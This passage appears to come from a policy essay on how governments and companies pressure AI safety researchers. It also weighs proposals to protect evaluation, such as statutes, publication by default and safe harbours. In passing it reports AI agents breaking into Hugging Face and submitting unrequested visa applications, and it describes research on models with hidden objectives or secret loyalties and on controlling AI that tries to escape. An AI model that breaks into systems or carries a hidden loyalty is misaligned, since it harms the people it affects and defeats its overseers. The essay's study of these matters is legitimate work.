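Stamos left in November 2023. In June 2024 DiResta's contract was not renewed, another expired, and others on the team of eight were told to look for jobs elsewhere. The partnership announced on its website that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one. Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!"

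Stanford strongly disputed that it was dismantling the Observatory. A spokesperson said its work continued under new leadership, including research on child safety, a journal and a conference. The spokesperson also said the university was deeply concerned about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry". Jeff Hancock, the communication professor who took over what was left, already ran a separate laboratory that could absorb the child safety work, but the election research ended.

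No official ordered that research to stop, and Stanford never said that it had given in. The group had also struggled to raise money, which might have ended it anyway, though donors had an obvious reason to be nervous. But a lack of money alone is unlikely to explain why Stanford gave up only the topic that Jordan was investigating. The research on child abuse survived, and nobody in Congress had objected to it. This difference is the best evidence of political pressure.

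The two disputes ended differently, although Stanford defended its researchers in both. Hellman's papers were already finished, and the NSA could do nothing to suppress them once he had presented them. The Observatory had to restart its election work at every election, which required new funding and new staff willing to let a committee read their emails. Most AI evaluation also has to be renewed, because tests of last year's model are weak evidence about this year's.

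### What governments have done to AI researchers

No government is known to have closed an independent AI safety organisation. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, apparently without any minister's involvement. The institute, which had done much to establish the field, blamed years of administrative conflict with the philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising.

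The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British group that studies AI policy, began inside that institute and became the target of the clearest American attempt to use state power against an AI safety non-profit. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre's work in the United States. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes the letter as a request for a Justice Department investigation. In the letter itself, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, Cruz said the Centre should register as a foreign agent and asked for three sets of records to help his own investigation: the Centre's registration date, its correspondence with the department about registering, and its communications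 with the department's AI initiative.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who engage in political activity in the United States at the direction of a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation, to register and disclose their work and payments. Cruz could easily show political activity, because the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and met policymakers in Washington, and was about to host a conference in San Francisco with UK AISI. He also anticipated the defence that this was scholarship. The act's academic exemption covers only people whose activities are solely academic.

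Cruz was less convincing about who was directing whom. He called the Centre the "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that it had to register, although the act puts that duty on the agent. The Centre's American branch might count as the agent of its British parent. But the real suspicion behind the letter was that European governments were using the Centre to regulate American companies. As evidence, Cruz cited research collaborations and a shared conference, but no instructions or payments. He also wrongly called UK AISI a regulator.

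Cruz's stated purpose was transparency, and Americans do have an interest in knowing who pays to influence their laws. But he spent much of the letter arguing against the Centre's opinions. He described its concern with unemployment and inequality as "left-wing social policy" and linked AI regulation to censorship. Nothing public suggests that the Justice Department acted on the letter. In February 2025 the next attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made prosecuting a think tank much less likely.

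In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate attempts by China and other adversaries to turn American policy and opinion against data centres (Yocom, 2026, *Cotton to DOJ*). Also in 2026, the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation into conflicts of interest involving non-profits, which targeted OpenAI and the personal investments of its chief executive, Sam Altman (Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*). Neither was about safety research, but an opponent of AI safety groups could borrow the arguments that foreigners are behind opposition to AI and that charities are misusing donors' money.

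AI non-profits have so far had more legal trouble from a company than from any government. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups that had criticised it, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding them. Several denied any connection with him and regarded the demands as intimidation. This was a company using the power of the courts rather than state action, but small groups still had to hire lawyers.

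### The Alan Turing Institute

The British government used funding to put pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The institute is a charity that a public research council and five universities founded in 2015. Some of its staff study the risks of AI, but it is not mainly a safety organisation. In 2024 it secured £100m of public funding over five years.

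In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, that the institute should make defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" the core of its work. He suggested that it would need leaders with a background in those fields, and said that the government could review its longer-term funding the following year. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave.

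Kyle had existing reasons to intervene. Critics had complained for years that the institute spread itself too thinly and had missed the rise of large language models. In December 2024 more than 90 of its staff signed a letter criticising its leadership, and the institute had begun cutting projects before Kyle wrote. But the projects it planned to drop included work on online safety, housing and health inequality, which a defence laboratory would not replace. In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission about how the institute was run, and warned that the threat to its funding could make it collapse.

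Kyle was directing research, since he asked for different work and did not try to hide any findings. He had no legal power to dismiss Innes, but he needed only to mention the next funding review to a charity that couldn't survive without the funding. A formally independent body can be nearly as easy for a minister to steer as an office in his own department.

### Subpoenas over foreign money

American politicians have meanwhile used stronger measures against other groups. On 21 July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, subpoenaed three left-wing non-profits: the research institute Tricontinental, the news outlet BreakThrough News, and The People's Forum, a Manhattan group that organises protests and classes. All three have reportedly taken money from Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai.

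The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, said the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting American charity law, and that shell companies and donor-advised funds had hidden the source of the money. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, so the public may see only the charity's name. In its subpoena letters, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) cited a Fox News report that more than $22 million had reached The People's Forum through Singham's fund between 2017 and 2022. Goldman Sachs ended the arrangement in early 2024, after much press coverage and well before any subpoena.

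The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* (2026) lists the records the groups had to produce, including their communications with Singham and with foreign officials about their finances and governance, contracts for projects involving foreigners, and documents on any foreigner who had given more than $5,000, directly or indirectly.

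The groups refused. A lawyer for The People's Forum called the inquiry an attack on "viewpoints with which the Committee leadership disagrees". Smith's correspondence lends her claim some support, since it also cited the group's opposition to the war against Iran and other Trump administration policies (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). Those opinions have no obvious bearing on whether tax law lets donors remain anonymous. On 6 October Smith threatened to summon individual BreakThrough journalists for questioning unless the outlet handed over the documents by 20 October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026, *Rep. Jason Smith targets press as chair of Ways and Means Committee*).

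Foreign influence on charities is a proper subject for a tax committee, and the reports about Singham are specific enough to justify questions. But a demand in the same terms would cover many AI safety groups with no connection to China. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped to build Skype, is one of the field's largest donors, and $5,000 is a small gift by the field's standards. An organisation that received such a demand would have to disclose its letters to him about its finances or pay lawyers to resist.

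### Visas and travel

In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. Four of them ran organisations that track or oppose online abuse and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. The fifth was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions. The European Commission condemned the bans.

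The measure was most serious for Ahmed, a permanent resident with an American wife and child, because the government could try to deport him. He sued, and within days a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from arresting or deporting him. The others lived outside the United States and could no longer attend meetings in Washington or visit the companies they study.

The same month, Reuters reported that American consulates had received a cable with instructions to look closely at applicants for skilled-worker visas who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Consulates were to reject those who had been involved in censoring protected speech in the United States. The existing wording could affect AI researchers, because many of the people who now test chatbots for dangerous behaviour once worked in the "trust and safety" teams of social media companies.

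The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might arrest one of them to gain leverage in negotiations. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the advice seems to have been aimed more at people who build AI than at those who study its risks. There is less evidence of special limits on what Chinese AI researchers publish, and the developer DeepSeek has continued to release detailed papers and the weights of its models.

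### The weak points of METR and Redwood Research

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then asked two small non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR, which grew out of the organisation Paul Christiano founded before he joined the US institute, measures what AI agents can do. Redwood Research studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it is trying to escape. Neither had official power, and no government institute published a comparable account. Anyone who wanted less public scrutiny of AI would have reason to look at how such groups keep operating.

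Redwood runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A grant of that size protects a small organisation for a while, but it also lets a single foundation decide its future. If each donor had a 20% chance of withdrawing when politicians attacked a grantee, an organisation with one donor would have a 20% chance of losing all its income. An organisation with five equal donors who decided independently would have about a 6% chance of losing more than half its income and almost no chance of losing all of it.

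The donors in this field don't decide independently, because they know one another, fund many of the same groups and would all see the same subpoena. If one investigation frightened all five at once, the chance of losing all funding would go back to 20%. An inquiry into Coefficient Giving would also affect a large part of the field without naming any researchers.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. That creates a risk of industry capture, since donors may be reluctant to fund research that lowers the value of their own shares. It also gives a government influence over research funding. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain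 risk, it threatened billions of dollars of the company's revenue. A similar blow after a listing could shrink grants to research organisations, even if the Pentagon did not intend it.

METR limits its dependence on industry money by taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. But when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could give the report less weight. If an official pressed the company to stop such a report, METR might learn only that approval was delayed. *NRA v. Vullo* forbids officials from using threats to make a company suppress someone else's speech, but a company that wants government contracts may comply without being threatened.

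The cryptographers' victory is a poor guide for AI researchers, mainly because AI researchers depend on access to models. Hellman needed a blackboard and a computer, and nothing from the NSA. Testers of unreleased models need the developer's permission. Without it they can still study released models, but these are usually less capable than the companies' newest internal systems, so outsiders would find out about the most serious dangers late.

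A sudden loss of funding can force staff on visas to leave the country. After losing a job, a worker on an H-1B, the usual American skilled-worker visa, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave, so they may not be able to live on savings while the organisation looks for money, as a citizen could. In September 2025 President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications, initially for a year, to discourage companies from replacing American workers. The fee wasn't aimed at researchers, but a large AI developer can afford it far more easily than a non-profit.

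Researchers whose visas are due for renewal also have a good reason not to sign a critical report, and nobody would record a missing signature as a withdrawn finding. The scientists Kempner studied changed their grant applications when they risked losing only money, which is less serious than losing a visa. An organisation can hire these researchers in London instead, but Cruz treated the Centre's British base and small American branch as evidence that it was a foreign agent.

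## Scenarios of wider state control and proposals for protection

Several writers have imagined a government moving beyond pressure on particular offices and researchers to take control of the leading AI companies, including their safety teams. Such a scenario can show that an outcome is possible, which assumptions it depends on and what early signs to look for, but not that it is likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, it has about a 33% chance of coming true.

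Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break that follows an invasion.

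### A government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until April 2024, when the company dismissed him for what it called a leak. He said the document was harmless and that he had annoyed managers by warning the board about poor security. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays forecasting that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI.

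He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Companies would then run huge numbers of copies and make years of progress in months, and the country with the resulting systems would have a decisive military advantage. No start-up could protect such systems from Chinese spies, so the government would step in. It could deal with the companies much as the Pentagon deals with its large contractors, so it might not buy them. But a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

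Only safety researchers with clearances would then be able to study the best models, and they would need permission to publish. Aschenbrenner thought government control could still help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on AI being so decisive in war that no government could leave it to companies. If AI is very useful but not decisive, the government can buy it like other software. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But by autumn 2026 President Trump was backing voluntary controls and outside audits, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, and his treasury secretary wanted the industry to police itself. The period Aschenbrenner named had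 not yet begun, so it is too early to call him wrong.

### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government was more likely to control AI companies by combining narrower powers than by taking them over. The government has since used or threatened several such powers against Anthropic, including export controls and the Defense Production Act.

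Safety researchers might hardly notice wider state control at first. An agency could ask a company to report dangerous findings, then require clearances for the staff who handle them, and later ask to see papers before publication. Each step would be fairly easy to defend. But if 20 members of a 60-person safety team were foreign citizens who couldn't get clearances, the team would lose a third of its people from its most sensitive work, even if no one were dismissed.

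This would amount to control of the companies only if officials used their powers towards a common end. They did not do so in 2026, when some were discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the Cabinet's factions on AI as "fiercely divided". A company can play divided agencies off against one another, but a researcher who has to satisfy several of them may decide it is safer not to publish.

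### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a more extreme possibility, that a leader could seize power with far fewer accomplices if AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers and officials. Without such systems, even dictators need these people to carry out their orders, and some may refuse.

The paper describes three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models it helps to create. A small group of politicians or company executives could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, strategy or weapons design.

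Safety researchers are among the people who could refuse to cooperate or raise the alarm. The head of an AI project might hand most of the research to AI systems, and then restrict the best models to a few trusted colleagues. The human researchers would then seem redundant, so the head would not need to purge them.

The argument depends mainly on AI being able to replace people in armies and ministries while only a few people control it. No government has yet replaced its staff on that scale. There is better evidence about secret loyalties. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send it questions failed. An independent auditor with only that access may therefore miss a secret loyalty.

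Davidson and his co-authors recommend outside audits and giving several parties access to the most capable systems. These measures are hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's project, because a single secure site would make theft harder but would also give its leaders the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

### How state control could help safety

The best argument for state control is security. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and few companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service on their own. The government has counter-intelligence officers, secure buildings and long experience of vetting staff, but it can't provide security quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how a national project might work, warns that most advanced chips come from Taiwan and that a project built with existing parts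 could contain Chinese sabotage. Moving the supply chains to America would take years.

Governments also have authority that non-profits lack. A regulator with legal powers could require a developer to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. Some tests require classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A university group couldn't do this properly because it isn't allowed to see the classified information needed to check the models' answers.

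Safety research can survive inside a secret programme. *Command and Control* (2013), by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes how engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, discovered that older bombs might detonate in an accident such as an aircraft fire. A Sandia vice-president put the warning in writing in 1974. The engineers had the access and expertise to find the problem, but they spent well over a decade pressing the government to fix or retire the weapons. Outsiders could do little to help because they didn't know about the warning.

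State control could make AI research safer, especially against theft. But most of the benefits come from secure buildings, legal powers and classified knowledge, and a government can use these without letting officials decide which results the public sees. Officials would need to make that decision only when a finding would itself help an attacker.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may recommend how much testing the government should do and who should do it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027.

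Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. According to Hindustan Times, its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the force's report will cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

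The force set up three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. None is specifically about testing models. The closest work is a study of risks by the president's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. David Sacks, a critic of Anthropic and OpenAI, will lead the study.

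Clayton seems to want more than voluntary promises. He said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He also cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic agents had submitted during testing as a reason to consider compulsory reporting. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

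The force could recommend leaving the testing with the Commerce Department or giving the intelligence agencies a larger role. The agencies have sought such a role, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The agencies would bring expertise and secure buildings, but their staff would probably publish less.

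The government could instead rely mainly on the companies' own auditors. The companies would then pay the people who check them, and might control the results. CNA reported that the companies that promised to hire auditors will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance with September's voluntary accord by 31 January 2027.

Officials would learn more from compulsory incident reports under any of these arrangements, but the public would learn more only if someone published them. Trump's Super Intelligence Force may change very little. Trump did not say what authority it had when he announced it, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* pointed out, and a later president could ignore its recommendations.

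### A statute for the US institute

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to establish the US institute in law. He said it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the institute by order, and might stop the secretary from rewriting its mission.

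In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of a broad AI law that would authorise $100m a year for three years for the institute, MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported. Later that month the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill for the institute, with $20m a year for six years. Obernolte called that "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed restoring the $100m and removing a cap on the number of technical experts, then withdrew both amendments to work out the right figures later.

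The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine it with other bills for a possible vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Combining them could make the bill harder to pass, because the original draft would also override some state AI laws, which unions and some safety advocates oppose. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in November's elections, according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Engadget, 2026), but the institute has supporters in both parties.

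The bill would authorise spending but not guarantee it, so Congress could later withhold the institute's funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. A badly written law could also make a narrow mission permanent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports a statute but wants the institute to focus on technical standards. If Congress took his advice and said little about testing, a later official who wanted to stop the tests could cite the law as justification.

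### Fixed terms for directors

A fixed term is meant to stop a government from replacing a director after an unwelcome report, but it offers little protection if the president can end it early. A fixed term might have given the US institute some stability in 2026, when the institute lost two heads within three months.

The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but the law expressly allows earlier removal. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. He said she had rigged the figures, but offered no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

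Congress could try to bar the commerce secretary from removing the institute's director except for misconduct or neglect. *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether such protection is lawful for officials whom a department head appoints. A new government might then have to keep a poor director for years. A fixed term also doesn't ensure that the post is filled, so a government that dislikes an institute can leave it with an acting head.

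### Publication by default

Five weeks after Commissioner McEntarfer's dismissal, her former staff still published another weak jobs report on schedule. The bureau announces its release dates in advance, so everyone notices if a report is late.

An AI institute could work in a similar way. The law might require it to publish every evaluation within 90 days. An official could remove an attack method only after certifying in writing that the passage would help an attacker, and would have to leave in the model's name and score. Officials could no longer stop publication with a simple instruction, as they did in June 2026. Senator Ted Budd's request to allow publication where possible is much weaker because it lets officials decide what is possible.

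The main danger is that officials would use the exception for anything embarrassing. A public register that listed each test when it began would help, because outsiders could then see which reports were missing. Such a register needs enforcement, as the one in medicine shows. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of the trials they checked had results posted on time, and the regulator had not fined anyone.

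Publication by default could also discourage companies from volunteering their models for testing. Congress could avoid this by making testing compulsory, but after *Slaughter*, giving the institute the power to compel it might reduce the institute's independence from the president.

### Scientific integrity rules

Many American agencies have integrity rules that forbid officials to alter or suppress findings for political reasons. Staff can cite these rules when a superior asks them to change a finding, but enforcement is usually the problem.

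In 2019 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, published an unsigned statement supporting Trump's mistaken claim that a hurricane had threatened Alabama. The statement criticised the agency's own forecasters, who had correctly told the public that Alabama was safe. An outside review found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken the agency's integrity policy. Trump later nominated him to run the agency permanently, and the Senate confirmed him in 2025.

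A president can also change the rules on scientific integrity. In May 2025 Trump told agencies to return to their integrity policies of January 2021 and to put senior political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. The White House said that too much published research could not be reproduced and that the public had lost trust in science. Critics feared that appointees would treat unwelcome findings as violations. A statute would be harder to change, and Paul Tonko, a Democratic congressman, has proposed one several times. It would still need an enforcer who doesn't report to the officials under investigation.

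### Several funders and several countries

Cutting a single grant is less likely to silence a researcher who has several funders. British and Canadian public bodies, charities, Amazon and Anthropic helped pay for UK AISI's Alignment Project when it began in 2025. No single minister can withdraw all of that money, though a researcher might hesitate to embarrass Amazon or Anthropic. Applying to several funders also takes time away from research, and one investigation may frighten a whole group of friendly foundations.

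The House Science Committee also voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent, Roll Call reported. The resource would give academics computing power and data they could not afford on their own. Researchers would then depend less on companies but more on the federal government, which could cut off their access.

Testing teams in other countries protect against publication control, because an American official can't order a British institute to withhold a report. The teams need comparable tests, and UK AISI made this easier in 2024 by releasing Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. Duplication is expensive because each country needs its own experts and computers. The protection may also fail when the findings matter most, since allies that depend on American intelligence may agree to withhold a report, and an export-control order can cut foreign testers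 off from an American model.

### Safe harbours and whistleblowers

Outside testers often have to break a company's terms of use because they try to make its models misbehave. The company could close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Independent reviewers, for example at universities, could decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers.

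This proposal would mainly prevent companies from shutting out critics. It might also make it harder for an official to have a critic quietly shut out, since the company would have to break a public promise. Companies would have to spend time distinguishing researchers from criminals posing as researchers. The proposal wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models, and a company's promise can't prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges. In 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law, but a future attorney general could withdraw that policy, and it may not cover every kind of AI safety test.

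Since January 2026, a California whistleblower law has protected employees who assess serious risks at leading AI companies when they report a catastrophic danger to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Obernolte and Trahan's draft also includes whistleblower protections, but it would replace at least part of California's law with federal rules. If the state's protections disappeared, an employee who thought federal officials had suppressed a finding might have to report it to the federal government.

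Government testers could lose whistleblower protection if their work moved to the intelligence agencies. Employees of the National Security Agency are not covered by the main federal whistleblower law and generally have to report concerns to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. Inspectors general are not fully independent of the president, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Letting testers go straight to the press would avoid that problem but could also reveal dangerous methods. A committee whose members hold security clearances is a reasonable compromise, but it helps only if they are willing to act on what testers tell them.
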